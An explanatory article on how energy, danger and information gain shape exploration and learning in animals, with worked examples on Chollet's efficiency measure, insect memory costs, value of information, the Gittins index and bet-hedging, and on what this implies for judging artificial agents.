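# Energy, danger and information gain in exploration: what evolution implies for how agents should learn about an environment

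## What is the argument that intelligence evolved to explore efficiently?

Exploration is acting in order to learn about an environment. Animals explore new territory, children explore whatever they can reach, and artificial agents explore games and simulated worlds. Explorers gain information, but they also use energy and may come to harm. Some researchers argue that if minds evolved when exploring took a lot of energy and was dangerous, a capable learner should get its information with little energy and risk, and people who build artificial agents should hold them to the same standard. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, sketched the main pieces of this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Biologists and decision theorists had already worked on several of these pieces.

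A worker honeybee spends the first part of its adult life inside the hive. Before it starts to collect food, it makes orientation flights over several days to learn what the hive entrance looks like and how the surrounding land is laid out. Skipping these flights would save energy and delay exposure to predators and bad weather, but would probably make the bee worse at finding its way home. Prado, Requier and colleagues (2020), in *Honeybee lifespan*, tagged 3,786 newly emerged workers at two sites in France and logged their exits and returns until they died. Of the bees with usable records, about 40% died before day 15 and about half never became foragers. Among the foragers, those with a longer gap between their first flight and first foraging trip tended to have longer working lives.

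That last result is a correlation. Prado and colleagues point out that flight muscles and metabolism also mature during those days, so learning may not fully explain it. Also, not every early death happened on a learning flight, since young bees also leave the hive to empty their guts.

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* also give up food. *The role of learning-walk related multisensory experience in rewiring visual circuits* (Rössler, Grob and Fleischmann, 2022) describes how a novice spends two to three days walking loops around the nest entrance and stopping to look back towards it, during which it brings home no food. An ant's foraging period averages only about seven days. The walks seem hard to shorten, because ants in displacement experiments needed at least two days of them to memorise the surrounding panorama well enough to get home.

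### The terms

The alternative to exploration is exploitation, which means acting on current knowledge to get the best known return. A forager that flies back to yesterday's flowers is exploiting, though it can also explore on the same trip.

Every explorer starts with priors, which are what it knows or assumes before it meets a task, whether from evolution, design or earlier training. Chollet's examples of human priors include the grasp reflex of infants and the expectation that objects do not suddenly cease to exist. He describes evolution as a very low-bandwidth channel from the environment to the genes, which can carry only information that matters to survival and stays stable over long periods. This limit affects the ants, which steer by the sun. The sun's path across the sky depends on the season and the place, so, as Rössler and colleagues explain, an ant cannot inherit a representation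 of it and has to calibrate its compass after it leaves the nest.

Fitness is an organism's expected contribution of offspring to later generations. Honeybee workers rarely reproduce, so their fitness depends on the colony's reproduction, which suffers when half a cohort dies before foraging.

Information gain is the reduction in an agent's uncertainty produced by an observation. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy,

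H = −Σ p log₂ p,

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes and p is the probability of each. The unit is the bit. (Natural logarithms give nats instead, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) Suppose a fair coin lies under a cup. Each side has probability 0.5, so H is exactly 1 bit, and an agent that lifts the cup gains 1 bit. Now suppose the coin lands heads nine times in ten. Then H = 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322, or about 0.47 bits. Lifting the cup gains less than half as much on average, because the agent could have guessed heads and usually been right.

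Most observations in nature are less reliable than lifting a cup. If the coin is fair and the agent only hears from a witness who is right nine times in ten, it gains 0.53 bits of information and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain.

Bits measure how much an agent has learned, but not whether it was worth knowing. For this reason, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2018) write in *The fitness value of information*, behavioural biologists tend to prefer the value of information, which is how much better an agent can expect to do by learning something before it decides. If a fair coin is hidden under a cup and the agent's best choice doesn't depend on how it landed, lifting the cup gains one bit but has no value.

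### What Chollet wrote about energy and risk

Chollet's paper is mostly about how to measure intelligence in machines. He objected that researchers judged AI systems by their skill at particular tasks, because anyone can produce that skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring information efficiency, which is how much new skill a system gains from a given amount of priors and experience, and wrote a formula for it.

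Section II.2.2 of the paper considers what else a learner might economise on. Chollet lists computation, time, energy and risk. Computation includes what the learner uses to acquire a skill and what the finished skill uses when it runs. Time is the delay before the learner has the skill. Energy, which he thinks matters for biological systems in particular, goes into acquiring the skill, exercising it, and going through the experience that teaches it. Where collecting experience is dangerous, one might prefer safe experience even if it uses more resources or is less information-efficient. He relates this to evolution, where some kinds of novelty-seeking that would speed up learning may also be more dangerous.

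He then adds that a learner's information efficiency is often a fair proxy for how well it saves energy and avoids danger. He gives no evidence for this, but presumably the reasoning is that a learner that needs fewer trials uses less energy and meets fewer predators. This is in tension with his remark about novelty-seeking, which describes a case where the faster way to learn is more dangerous.

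An example with invented figures shows how the measures can rank the same options differently. An animal new to a field has to find out which one of eight burrows is empty. Each is equally likely, so the animal needs three bits of information, which it can get in two ways. It could run to an open mound from which it can see all eight burrows at once, using 2 kilojoules and running a 1% chance of death. Or it could take three short looks from cover, each of which rules out half the remaining burrows, using 1 kilojoule and running a 0.1% chance of death per look.

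- Energy efficiency, how little energy a learner spends to reach a given skill or gain given information, favours the mound: 0.67 kilojoules per bit against 1.
- Risk efficiency, how little danger a learner runs for the same result, favours the cover: about 0.1% per bit against 0.33%.

Which method is more information-efficient depends on how one counts experience. The mound takes fewer looks, but the two methods tie on Chollet's formal measure, which counts only the relevant and new information in the experience. The proxy is therefore looser than it first appears, because his measure deliberately does not penalise a learner for sitting through noise or repeating what it has already absorbed, while an animal uses energy and faces danger on those outings as on any others.

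Chollet's formula includes none of this. He suggested that others might add energy and risk as penalty terms, and he expected these terms to matter in specialised applications of AI. But he thought information efficiency was the most useful thing to work on at the time.

### The argument in steps

Chollet never assembled these remarks into a single chain of reasoning. Put in order, with the biology filled in, the argument runs as follows.

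1. Exploring costs energy and exposes the explorer to harm.
2. Information repays that cost only through better action later.
3. Natural selection acts on the net result.
4. So evolved learners should get their information cheaply and safely.
5. So people should judge artificial agents by how cheaply and safely they get theirs.

Biologists can test whether exploring puts an animal at a disadvantage, one species at a time. *The Glass is Half-Full*, a paper on animals in unfamiliar environments, lists the likely disadvantages as a higher risk of predation, because an exploring animal is more exposed and less vigilant, plus the energy it uses and the meals it misses. How large the disadvantage is depends on what the animal would otherwise be doing. Prado and colleagues found that honeybees that had already started foraging ran a constant risk of death of about 9% per hour of foraging. Exploring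 therefore looks much more dangerous than staying in the hive, but perhaps not unusually dangerous compared with collecting nectar.

The claim that information benefits an animal only through later action is theoretical, and it follows almost directly from the definition of information's value. Bergstrom and Lachmann define the value of a cue as the difference between the best payoff an agent can expect if it responds to the cue and the best it can expect if it doesn't. If the animal would do the same thing whatever it observed, the difference is zero. The action may come much later, though. *The Glass is Half-Full* defines exploratory behaviour as gathering information that does not have to satisfy any immediate need. An observer who sees an animal return from a trip with no visible gain therefore can't conclude that the trip was wasted, which makes inefficiency hard to prove in the field.

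The claim about natural selection is theoretical too. Field and Bonsall (2017), in *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial*, argue that biologists should not value information separately from the fitness lost in collecting it, since selection "acts on the process as a whole". In their model, information never lowers an organism's expected fitness if collecting it does no harm. If collecting it reduces fitness, the organism can do better by staying ignorant. Bergstrom and Lachmann similarly define the fitness value of information as the largest loss of fitness that selection would favour accepting to get it.

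These premises lead to two predictions about evolved learners. The first, from the 2001 theoretical paper *Metabolically Efficient Information Processing*, is that an organism should acquire information until the marginal value of exploring equals its marginal cost. The second is that an optimal sensory system gathers that information, however much it is, using the least energy. The second prediction is more robust because it holds even when nobody can work out how much the information is worth. Both predictions describe an optimum, which selection doesn't guarantee. Selection favours the better of the existing variants in the environments their ancestors lived in, so whether real animals come close to the optimum is an empirical question.

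The word "should" then changes its meaning, from what biologists ought to find in evolved learners if the premises hold to a recommendation for artificial agents. Facts about bees can't support that recommendation without a further premise about what people want from machines. In practice, a machine also has no common measure for energy and danger unless a designer supplies one. For an animal, both ultimately count in expected offspring, so fitness determines how much energy is worth using to avoid a given danger. In the burrow example, that would decide between the mound and the cover.

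Chollet argued for measuring efficiency because enough built-in knowledge or training data can make a system skilled at a task even if it generalizes poorly. He did not base this argument on evolution, and he mentioned energy and risk only as things people may also consider when comparing two systems.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded and which builds tests of machine intelligence, has since gone further. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) states that "Intelligence is efficiency." *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on its benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games, names data, time, compute and risk as resources that an intelligent system should conserve. Risk includes death in the game, lost progress and wasted energy. The Foundation combines all of these into action efficiency, meaning how few moves an agent needs to solve an environment it has never met, reasoning that fewer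 actions mean less exposure to hazards. It calls this decision "opinionated", and it makes Chollet's proxy the benchmark's scoring rule.

In *On a measure of intelligence*, Gurevich (2024) finds it hard to deny that efficiency in acquiring skills is a manifestation of intelligence, but he doubts that the whole notion of intelligence reduces to it. If he is right, the recommendation about artificial agents still holds in a weaker form, with efficiency as one standard among several.

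A hypothesis in *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) offers a way to connect the biology to machines without recommending anything. It concerns agents that cannot stop interacting with their surroundings, have coarse or noisy senses, and use up resources whenever they act, keep memories or change policy often. The hypothesis is that these demands on resources will push an agent towards better prediction and more selective control even if nobody rewards it for either. If that is right, machines under pressures like an animal's would come to economise much as animals do. An agent is under very little of that pressure if someone else pays for its electricity and it can restart after every fatal mistake.

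## How much energy do exploring and learning cost an animal?

An animal has to find all of its own energy, and it uses some of that energy in four ways when it learns about an environment: moving around, running its senses, keeping its brain alive and forming memories. The brain uses energy whether or not the animal explores. Biologists call this a constitutive cost, which an animal bears for having an ability even when it isn't using it. They call the energy used in actually learning or remembering an induced cost. Only the extra energy that one more exploratory trip would use counts against making it, so a large brain does not by itself make exploring a poor use of energy.

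### Moving and sensing

An animal that needs to search more space can either travel farther or sense farther. MacIver, Patankar and Shirgaonkar (2010), in *Energy-Information Trade-Offs between Movement and Sensing*, worked out how much energy each option would take for the black ghost knifefish, a South American river fish that hunts water fleas and other small prey at night. The fish generates a weak electric field, and receptors all over its skin detect the small voltage changes that nearby prey cause.

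The knifefish would need much more energy to sense prey further away. Its signal weakens on the way out to the prey and again on the way back, so the returning power falls with the fourth power of distance, and doubling the detection distance takes 2⁴ = 16 times as much energy. In another South American electric fish, generating the signal took 3–22% of the animal's total metabolic rate. The knifefish uses about 350 joules a day, so at 22% its signal would take about 80 joules a day and let it detect prey up to 3 cm away. Detecting them at 6 cm would take about 1,280 joules a day, nearly four times the animal's total daily energy use.

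The knifefish instead changes how it swims. It searches with its head tilted down, so that its long sensory field sweeps a larger cross-section of water. Tilting also pushes more of the body against the water. MacIver and colleagues towed a cast of a fish through a tank at 15 cm per second and measured a drag of 2.0 millinewtons when it was level, and 5.2 and 8.1 at two steeper angles. The energy needed to reach one prey animal is then

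E = F / (ρA),

where F is the drag force, ρ is the number of prey per cubic metre and A is the cross-section that the sensory field sweeps. Tilting roughly doubles A. If the fish kept up its speed, F would rise by at least as much and tilting would save nothing. But the model holds swimming power constant at 0.3 milliwatts, so the tilted fish slows down, which reduces the drag. On that assumption the energy per prey falls from slightly over 25 microjoules to about 15, a saving of around 40%.

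This is a calculation, not a measurement on live fish, and the best angle in the model is steeper than the one the fish use, partly because the fin pushes less effectively when the fish is tilted. The search also uses very little energy compared with what a successful catch provides. A water flea contains 1–2 joules, and reaching one takes only about a quarter of a millijoule, even after a tenfold allowance for losses in digestion and muscle. That figure assumes the prey density in the model, which is at the high end of the range for these rivers.

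The energy saved also depends on anatomy. A fish whose sensory field was as tall as it was long would gain nothing by tilting. If the knifefish could swivel its field without moving its body, as many animals can swivel their eyes, it would need less than half the energy per prey. Movable eyes also use energy, because the brain has to keep track of where they are pointing, and in mammals nervous tissue uses about 20 times as much energy as the same mass of muscle. Carrying sense organs takes energy too. A fly uses about 3% of its energy supply to keep its visual system in the air.

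Blue crabs offer some evidence that animals respond to this trade-off. As MacIver and colleagues recount, a crab following a smell upstream turns its body slightly into the current, which helps it locate the source but increases drag. When experimenters sped up the flow enough, the crabs stopped turning.

### Keeping a brain

The human brain uses about 20 watts, which is 20% of what the body uses at rest, according to *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation* (Girard, Jiang and van Rossum, 2023). Much of this energy goes into sending signals between neurons. An animal doesn't necessarily give anything up to have a bigger brain, though, since a better brain might help it find enough extra food to make up for the energy the brain uses. Selection experiments come closer to testing whether there is a trade-off.

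Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, defend their interpretation of one such experiment, on guppies. Because the researchers couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let each pair breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They continued the line with offspring of the pairs whose brains were largest or smallest for their body size. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency* describes three replicates, each starting from 75 pairs. After two generations, the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9% in relative brain size, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*.

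Large-brained female fish did better in a learning task, and Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) later found, in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, that large-brained males learned a maze faster. The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, as expected if brain tissue competes with the rest of the body for resources. The evidence that larger brains improve learning is mixed. Two other biologists, Healy and Rowe, disputed that the females' task showed better learning. By the fifth generation the gap in brain size had grown to 15.4%, but *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that, in a later test, brain size did not predict the strategies the fish used when the rewarded choice kept switching.

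Selection for bigger brains appears to have harmed parasitic wasps and brought them no benefit. In *No gains for bigger brains*, van der Woude, Groothuis and Smid (2019) selected *Nasonia vitripennis*, a tiny wasp that lays its eggs in fly pupae, on the ratio of head width to body length for 25 generations. The wasps bred for large brains ended up with 16% more neuropil (the tissue in which neurons connect) than those bred for small ones, but they remembered a rewarded odour no better and died sooner.

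The comparison with unselected wasps makes it doubtful that big brains caused the early deaths. The large-brained line had almost exactly as much neuropil as the unselected wasps and still died younger. Its wasps had smaller bodies, so their brains were larger relative to body size, and small wasps tend to live shorter lives anyway, as van der Woude and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that a single training session shortened the lives of large-brained and unselected wasps, though not of small-brained ones. This could be an effect of memory, but the trained wasps had also spent an hour drilling into pupae to lay eggs, which the untrained ones had not.

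### Forming memories

The best evidence for an induced cost comes from the fruit fly *Drosophila*, which can store a lasting memory in two forms. Long-term memory requires the fly to make new proteins and usually forms only after repeated training with rests in between. Anaesthesia-resistant memory needs no new proteins and can form without the rests, but it fades within about four days. Researchers can therefore compare flies that have learned the same thing but used different amounts of energy to store it.

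Mery and Kawecki (2005), in *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, trained flies to associate an odour with a mechanical shock, then took away their food and water. Flies that had formed long-term memories died on average four hours earlier than control flies. Alzforum, a research news site, gave the reduction as 19%. Anaesthesia-resistant memory had no detectable effect. Because the flies lacked water as well as food, their survival time depended on resistance to both dehydration and hunger, so it does not measure energy use alone.

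Plaçais, de Tredern and colleagues (2017), in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body*, found that flies drank twice as much sugar solution in the four hours after spaced training as flies that had received the same odours and shocks separately. The trained flies were not moving more, and they did not drink more when the water contained no sugar. Energy use rose in the mushroom body, the fly's main memory centre, but not in the two other brain structures tested. When the researchers artificially raised energy use in the mushroom body, two training sessions produced a long-term memory that normally takes at least five. The extra energy use therefore seems to help trigger memory formation as well as fuel it.

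Girard and colleagues turned the starvation result into a quantity of energy. A fly uses about 7 microwatts and, after forming a long-term memory, dies about 4.5 hours (16,200 seconds) early. Multiplying the two gives

7 × 10⁻⁶ W × 16,200 s ≈ 0.11 J,

or about 110 millijoules. Jiang, Foyard and van Rossum (2024), in *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, who built a model of the danger of starving on these data, put a well-fed fly's whole reserve at about 1 joule, so a single memory would use roughly a tenth of it. If the memory holds about ten bits, which is little more than a guess, that comes to 10 millijoules per bit. Writing a bit to a solid-state drive takes some ten million times less.

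Girard and colleagues' estimate of 110 millijoules is very uncertain, with an error of 100 millijoules. Their second estimate, from the extra sugar, is 42 millijoules with a standard deviation of 160. They also can't explain where so much energy would go. They cite an estimate for mammals of about 9 picojoules an hour for the main chemical work at one changing synapse. A thousand such synapses would use 9 nanojoules an hour, a negligible part of the total. Either the fly's brain does something that uses far more energy than adjusting synapses, such as replaying what it has learned, or training changes the fly's body or behaviour in some way that the controls missed.

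If long-term memories take that much energy, a hungry fly would benefit from not forming them. Plaçais and Preat (2013), in *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory*, starved flies for about a day before and after training them to avoid an odour. A drug that blocks protein synthesis weakened the memories of fed flies but had no effect on those of starved ones, which suggests that the starved flies had stored the form of memory that takes less energy. Feeding them sugar just before training restored long-term memory.

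The researchers then used brief pulses of warmth to activate a small group of dopamine-releasing neurons, including those that normally start the formation of long-term memory. Starved flies began to form long-term memories again, but without food or water they died about 30% sooner than trained flies whose neurons had not been activated. Activating the neurons did not shorten the flies' lives when they received no training or when the odours and shocks came separately. This result is stronger than Mery and Kawecki's because it separates the effect of forming the memory from the effect of the experiences that produced it.

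Starved flies can still learn some things. *Compensatory enhancement of input maintains aversive dopaminergic reinforcement in hungry Drosophila* reports that flies starved for 24 hours avoided an odour paired with electric shock slightly better than fed flies did when tested immediately. Hungry flies also form long-term memories of odours that led them to sugar, after only one session. A shock supplies no energy, but Plaçais and Preat suggest that a sugar meal supplies more than forming the memory uses.

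Fly larvae ordinarily store a kind of memory that takes little energy to form. Metamorphosis rebuilds their brains, so a more durable memory might be wasted. Eschment, Franz and colleagues (2020), in *Insulin signaling represents a gating mechanism between different memory phases*, found that feeding larvae sugar for an hour before training made them form a protein-dependent memory and suppressed the low-energy one. An hour of yeast or a day of high-calorie food did not suppress the low-energy memory. The larvae seem to respond to sugar in particular rather than to how much energy they have overall.

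Researchers also disagree about how much energy an animal needs to keep a memory. In the model in Karbowski (2019), *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, the energy a memory requires rises in proportion to how long it lasts. Leadbeater and Watrobska (2025), in *What could evolve in the evolution of memory?*, point to leaf-cutting ants, which lose the extra synaptic connections that accompany a new memory but keep the memory. If that pattern is common, animals spend most of the energy when they form a memory, and the average energy per use falls each time they use it.

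### Do better learners live worse?

The fly experiments concern storing a memory. Results conflict on whether being good at learning also has drawbacks for an animal. In *Learning ability and longevity*, Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008) found that flies from long-lived lines learned almost 40% less well than others early in life, although the difference disappeared with age. They concluded that there is an evolutionary trade-off between learning ability and lifespan.

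Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, looked for the same kind of trade-off in *Nasonia* wasps and mostly did not find it. Ten generations of selection for quickly learning which colour signalled a host raised the wasps' average score from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 means no learning and 100 means a perfect preference. Untrained wasps from the selected lines were no smaller than those from the unselected lines, and had as much fat and as many eggs and offspring. Memory faded in the same pattern over five days in both groups.

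The experiment found no significant difference in lifespan, but it could easily have missed a moderate reduction. The hazard, or probability of dying within a given unit of time, was 22% higher in the selected wasps, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% lower to 69% higher. The wasps also had unlimited honey and water, and any reduction in lifespan might appear only when food is scarce.

Twenty-two generations after selection for fast learning stopped, the wasps still learned better than the unselected lines, though less well than wasps that the researchers had kept selecting every six or seven generations. If fast learning were a serious handicap, it should have disappeared quickly. Liefting and colleagues take the slow decline as a sign of a small constitutive cost.

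Even a clear link between good learning and a short life would not prove that one takes energy from the other. Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues (2025), in *Nematode mind*, list other ways in which it could arise. The same genes may influence both traits, development may tie them together, or selection may favour particular combinations. Their own experiment on the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* shows how tangled these traits can be. Worms with one mutated gene matured faster, lived shorter lives under stressful light and tended to be worse at learning to avoid an odour. Here poor learning and early death went together, the opposite of what a simple energy trade-off predicts. (The learning deficit was statistically significant in one of two analyses.)

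The premise that learning is costly is therefore solid for one process in one animal, the formation of long-term memories in fruit flies that are short of food and water. It may hold more widely, but the evidence is mixed. Leadbeater and Watrobska cite work in which repeated training reduced survival or egg-laying in honeybees and in flies bred for fast learning, but also a more natural experiment on bumblebee queens that found no such effect. Having the ability to learn, as opposed to using it, probably does have a cost, but that cost is often small and may barely affect an animal with plenty of food.

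Liefting and colleagues suspect that the main drawbacks of fast learning are the time it takes, the mistakes an animal makes before it has learned, and the trouble it gets into by quickly learning something that proves unreliable. These may matter more than the energy that learning uses.

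## When is information worth its price?

In *Information and its use by animals in evolutionary ecology*, Dall, Giraldeau and colleagues (2005) called information "a crucial currency" for animals, because a better-informed animal can fit its behaviour more closely to a changing world. Working out what a piece of information is worth takes some decision theory.

### Defining the value of information

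McNamara and Dall published a formal definition for biology in 2010, which Field and Bonsall later used in their own model. An animal doesn't know which of several states the world is in. It gives state i the probability pᵢ and has to choose an action u, which is worth Vᵢ(u) in expected offspring if the state is i. With no further information, the best it can expect is

max over u of Σ pᵢVᵢ(u).

Now suppose the animal observes something, x, before it chooses. It uses Bayes' rule to turn each pᵢ into an updated probability qᵢ(x), then takes the best action given those. The value of information is the average improvement:

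value = E[max over u of Σ qᵢ(x)Vᵢ(u)] − max over u of Σ pᵢVᵢ(u).

If observing is free, this value can't be negative. The animal could always ignore x and do what it was already going to do. Since the updated probabilities average out to the original ones, ignoring x would leave its expected result unchanged. Philosophers usually credit this argument to I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson, and Frank Ramsey had also reached the result in an unpublished note.

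If the same action is best after every possible observation, the two terms cancel and the value is zero. Field and Bonsall describe several ways this can happen. An animal under attack may have only one move that could save it. In other cases, an animal may be unable to respond to what it sees, or its surroundings may be so constant that it always sees the same thing. If looking causes a loss of c in any of these cases, its net value is −c.

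They suggest that this could help explain why sleeping animals stop monitoring their surroundings instead of just resting. An animal that can be sure of staying safe for a few hours gains nothing by keeping watch. (They don't deny that sleep has other functions.)

The guarantee that free information never hurts also assumes that the animal updates its beliefs and chooses perfectly. Field and Bonsall point out that real animals probably follow rules of thumb suited to typical observations. If most of the benefit comes from a few rare observations, a typical observation can leave such an animal slightly worse off, even when the information is free.

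### An example with two patches

Suppose a forager knows a patch that yields 5 units of food a day. A second patch, which it has never tried, yields 10 units a day with probability 0.3 and 2 units otherwise. The forager has T days left and can learn which yield the second patch has by spending one day there.

If it never tries the second patch, it gets 5T units. If it does try it, it can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 2 = 4.4 units on the first day. On each later day it feeds at whichever patch is better, so it can expect 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5 units. The total is

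4.4 + 6.5(T − 1) = 6.5T − 2.1.

This is more than 5T when T is greater than 1.4, so the trial is worthwhile if the forager has at least two days left. On average, the forager loses 0.6 units on the first day and gains 1.5 units on every day after that, for a net gain of 0.9 units over two days and 12.9 over ten.

The information gain doesn't change with T. The forager starts with −0.3 log₂ 0.3 − 0.7 log₂ 0.7 ≈ 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the second patch and ends the first day with none. A forager that valued only information gain would find the trial as attractive on its last day as with a hundred days left.

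The value of those 0.88 bits also depends on the known patch's yield. If the known patch yielded 11 units a day, the forager would stay there whatever it learned about the second patch. If it yielded 1 unit, the forager would leave in any case. Learning the second patch's yield in advance would be worth nothing in either situation. It would be worth most, 1.68 units a day, if the known patch yielded 4.4 units, which is the second patch's average. The forager would then have no prior reason to prefer either patch, so what it learned would determine its choice.

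Weak evidence can be worth nothing even when the choice is fairly close. Suppose the known patch yields 5 units again, and the forager can smell the second patch from a distance. If the scent correctly indicates whether that patch is rich or poor 90% of the time, it is worth 1.14 units a day. If it is right only 55% of the time, it still carries about 0.006 bits of information but is worth nothing, because even after an encouraging scent the forager would expect only 4.75 units from the second patch and would stay where it was.

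This isn't true of every problem. In *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), a model of self-replicating individuals in a fluctuating environment, the first small amount of information is the most valuable, and each further amount adds less. An animal that can adjust its behaviour by degrees also doesn't need to wait for evidence strong enough to make it switch. For such animals, *A general expression for the reproductive value of information* finds that the value of information is proportional to how quickly behaviour changes with it.

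### The time horizon

The two-patch forager should explore if it has enough time left to use what it finds. The simulations in *The Glass is Half-Full* show the same effect in a more complicated setting, where a forager enters an unfamiliar landscape of food patches that regrow after being eaten from. The forager leaves a patch when it expects to do better elsewhere, so one that overestimates how good the landscape is leaves sooner and visits more new patches.

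Each run ended after the forager had eaten 100, 1,000 or 10,000 units of food, and the measure of success was how fast it ate. Some foragers remembered every patch they had visited but never revised their estimate of the landscape as a whole. Among these, the ones that did best in the longest runs had an estimate that was 20% too high, while in the shortest runs the most accurate estimate was best. Foragers that could both remember patches and revise their estimates also did best in the long runs if they started out too optimistic.

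Optimism didn't help foragers that couldn't remember where patches were. They did best when they knew the landscape's true average from the start, because finding an unusually good patch was of little use if they couldn't go back to it.

The model probably makes exploration look better than it is for many real animals, because it leaves out predators and assumes that travelling uses energy at the same rate as feeding.

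### The Gittins index

A forager with dozens of unknown patches would have to compare a huge number of possible sequences of trials. The statistician John Gittins found that, under certain conditions, the forager can instead rate each patch separately and choose the one with the highest rating. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) explains this rating by comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. For a food patch, the steps are as follows.

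1. Imagine that the only alternative to the unknown patch is one with a sure yield of k units a day.
2. Work out what the forager can expect if it tries the unknown patch and then keeps the better of the two.
3. Find the k at which trying the unknown patch and settling for the sure one are equally good. That k is the unknown patch's index.
4. Do this for every patch, go to the one with the highest index, and update its index after each visit.

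The index depends on how much the future counts. Suppose that after each day there is a probability γ that the forager gets another, so that it can expect 1/(1 − γ) days in all. For the unknown patch in the example, trying it and settling for k are equally good when

4.4 + (3 + 0.7k) × γ/(1 − γ) = k/(1 − γ).

The left side is the expected yield on the first day plus the expected yield from the better patch on all later days. Solving for k gives

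k = (4.4 − 1.4γ)/(1 − 0.7γ).

If the forager has only one day, γ is 0 and the index is 4.4, the patch's average yield. The index is 5.7 if the forager expects two days, 8.5 if it expects ten, and 9.8 if it expects a hundred. A forager that expects ten days should therefore leave a sure 8 units a day to try a patch that yields 4.4 on average, because it can return if the patch turns out to be poor.

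A simpler rule would be to choose the trial that most improves the expected result if the agent stops right after it. Scully and Terenin use a small puzzle to show how this rule can fail. An agent holds a prize worth 10 and may open one or both of two boxes, at a cost of 1 each, but can keep only one prize. Box A contains 14 with probability 1/2, and box B contains 18 with probability 1/5. Otherwise, each box is empty.

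If the agent could open only one box, A would be the better choice, because it adds 1 to the expected result while B adds 0.6. But the agent can open both, and starting with B gives an expected result of 11.4, against 11.3 for starting with A. If B contains the 18, the agent doesn't need to pay to open A, and if B is empty, it can still open A.

Ranking the boxes by their Gittins index gives the right order. Box B's index is the guaranteed prize g at which opening it just breaks even, so 0.2 × (18 − g) = 1 and g = 13. The same calculation gives 12 for box A. The difference between the two rules is small here, but it can be arbitrarily large in other versions of the puzzle.

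The proof that the index is optimal depends on several assumptions:

- The options are independent, so trying one reveals nothing about the others.
- Only the option that the agent chooses can change, and the reward depends only on that option's current state.
- The agent knows the odds for each option at the start and wants the highest expected total.
- Either later rewards count for less, by a constant factor per step, or the process is certain to end once the agent has worked through an option.

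Foraging violates most of these assumptions. Neighbouring patches tend to resemble each other, food regrows while the animal is elsewhere, and the energy needed to reach a patch depends on where the animal starts. Even a fixed deadline violates the second assumption, because a day in one patch leaves less time for all the others. To avoid this problem, the calculation above used a constant chance that each day is the last.

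Scully and Terenin quote Tor Lattimore, who described the setting that Gittins solved as the "miraculous case" in a course on information-directed sampling. This rule weighs the reward an agent gives up against the information it gains. They also describe problems in which the index is no longer optimal but still performs well. For animals, the index is therefore more useful for explaining why untested options should get a bonus than for predicting exactly which patch an animal will visit.

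### How much can a cue help a lineage grow?

The two-patch example and the Gittins index use averages for a single animal. These averages can mislead when the same drought or flood affects a whole population, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A lineage that multiplies by seven in most years and by zero in the others has a high average but soon dies out. Over many generations, selection favours the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate, which is the average logarithm of its yearly growth factor.

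Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) proved that bits put a limit on how much this rate can rise. The gain in growth rate from responding to a cue can't exceed the mutual information between the cue and the environment, which measures how much the cue reduces uncertainty about the environment on average:

I(E;C) = H(E) − H(E|C).

Here H(E) is the entropy of the environment, and H(E|C) is the average entropy remaining after the organism observes the cue. If half of all years are wet, H(E) is 1 bit, and a cue that is right nine times in ten provides 0.53 bits, the same amount as the witness to the coin toss.

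To see how this limits growth, consider a desert plant whose seeds must develop into one of two forms before they know what the year will be like. The wet-year form leaves 7 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one. The dry-year form leaves 3.5 offspring in a dry year and none in a wet one. If a fraction x of the seeds take the wet-year form, the lineage grows at

g = ½ log₂(7x) + ½ log₂(3.5(1 − x))

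doublings a year. This is highest when x is ½, the same as the proportion of wet years. The lineage then multiplies by 3.5 in wet years and 1.75 in dry ones, which is equivalent to √(3.5 × 1.75) ≈ 2.47 every year. Biologists call this strategy bet-hedging. It wastes half the seeds every year, but some always survive.

If the seeds could sense a perfect cue, they would all develop into the right form. The lineage would multiply by 7 or 3.5 each year, equivalent to a steady 4.95. This is exactly twice the factor without the cue, so one bit of information adds one doubling a year.

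With the cue that is right nine times in ten, the best strategy is for 90% of the seeds to follow it and 10% to develop into the other form. If they all followed it, the lineage would die out the first time it was wrong. With this split, the lineage multiplies by about 3.58 a year, which is 1.44 times the factor without a cue. The base-2 logarithm of 1.44 is 0.53, again equal to the mutual information. After ten years, the plants with the cue would have about 40 times as many descendants as those without.

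The numbers of offspring, 7 and 3.5, do not affect the size of the gain because they enter the growth rate as a separate term, which is the same with or without the cue. Bergstrom and Lachmann had already noticed that the numbers drop out in the simplest case. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces the mathematics to Kelly's work on gambling, in which a gambler who reinvests all winnings faces much the same problem as the plant.

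In the general case, the growth rate without a cue is

Σ p(e) log₂ d(e) − H(E) − D.

Here p(e) is the probability of environment e, and d(e) is the number of offspring left there by a form that can survive nowhere else. D is a penalty, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for spreading bets in proportions that differ from the true probabilities. It is zero if they match. A cue replaces H(E) with H(E|C) and D with a corresponding penalty D_C. Subtracting one growth rate from the other gives

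gain = I(E;C) − (D_C − D).

The bound follows if D_C is never smaller than D. To prove this, Donaldson-Matasci and her co-authors imagine an observer who can see which forms a lineage uses but not the cues it responds to. The observer would see the lineage use each form with a certain overall frequency. A lineage with no cue could copy those frequencies, and its penalty would be no greater than D_C. Its best strategy does at least as well, so D can't be greater than D_C.

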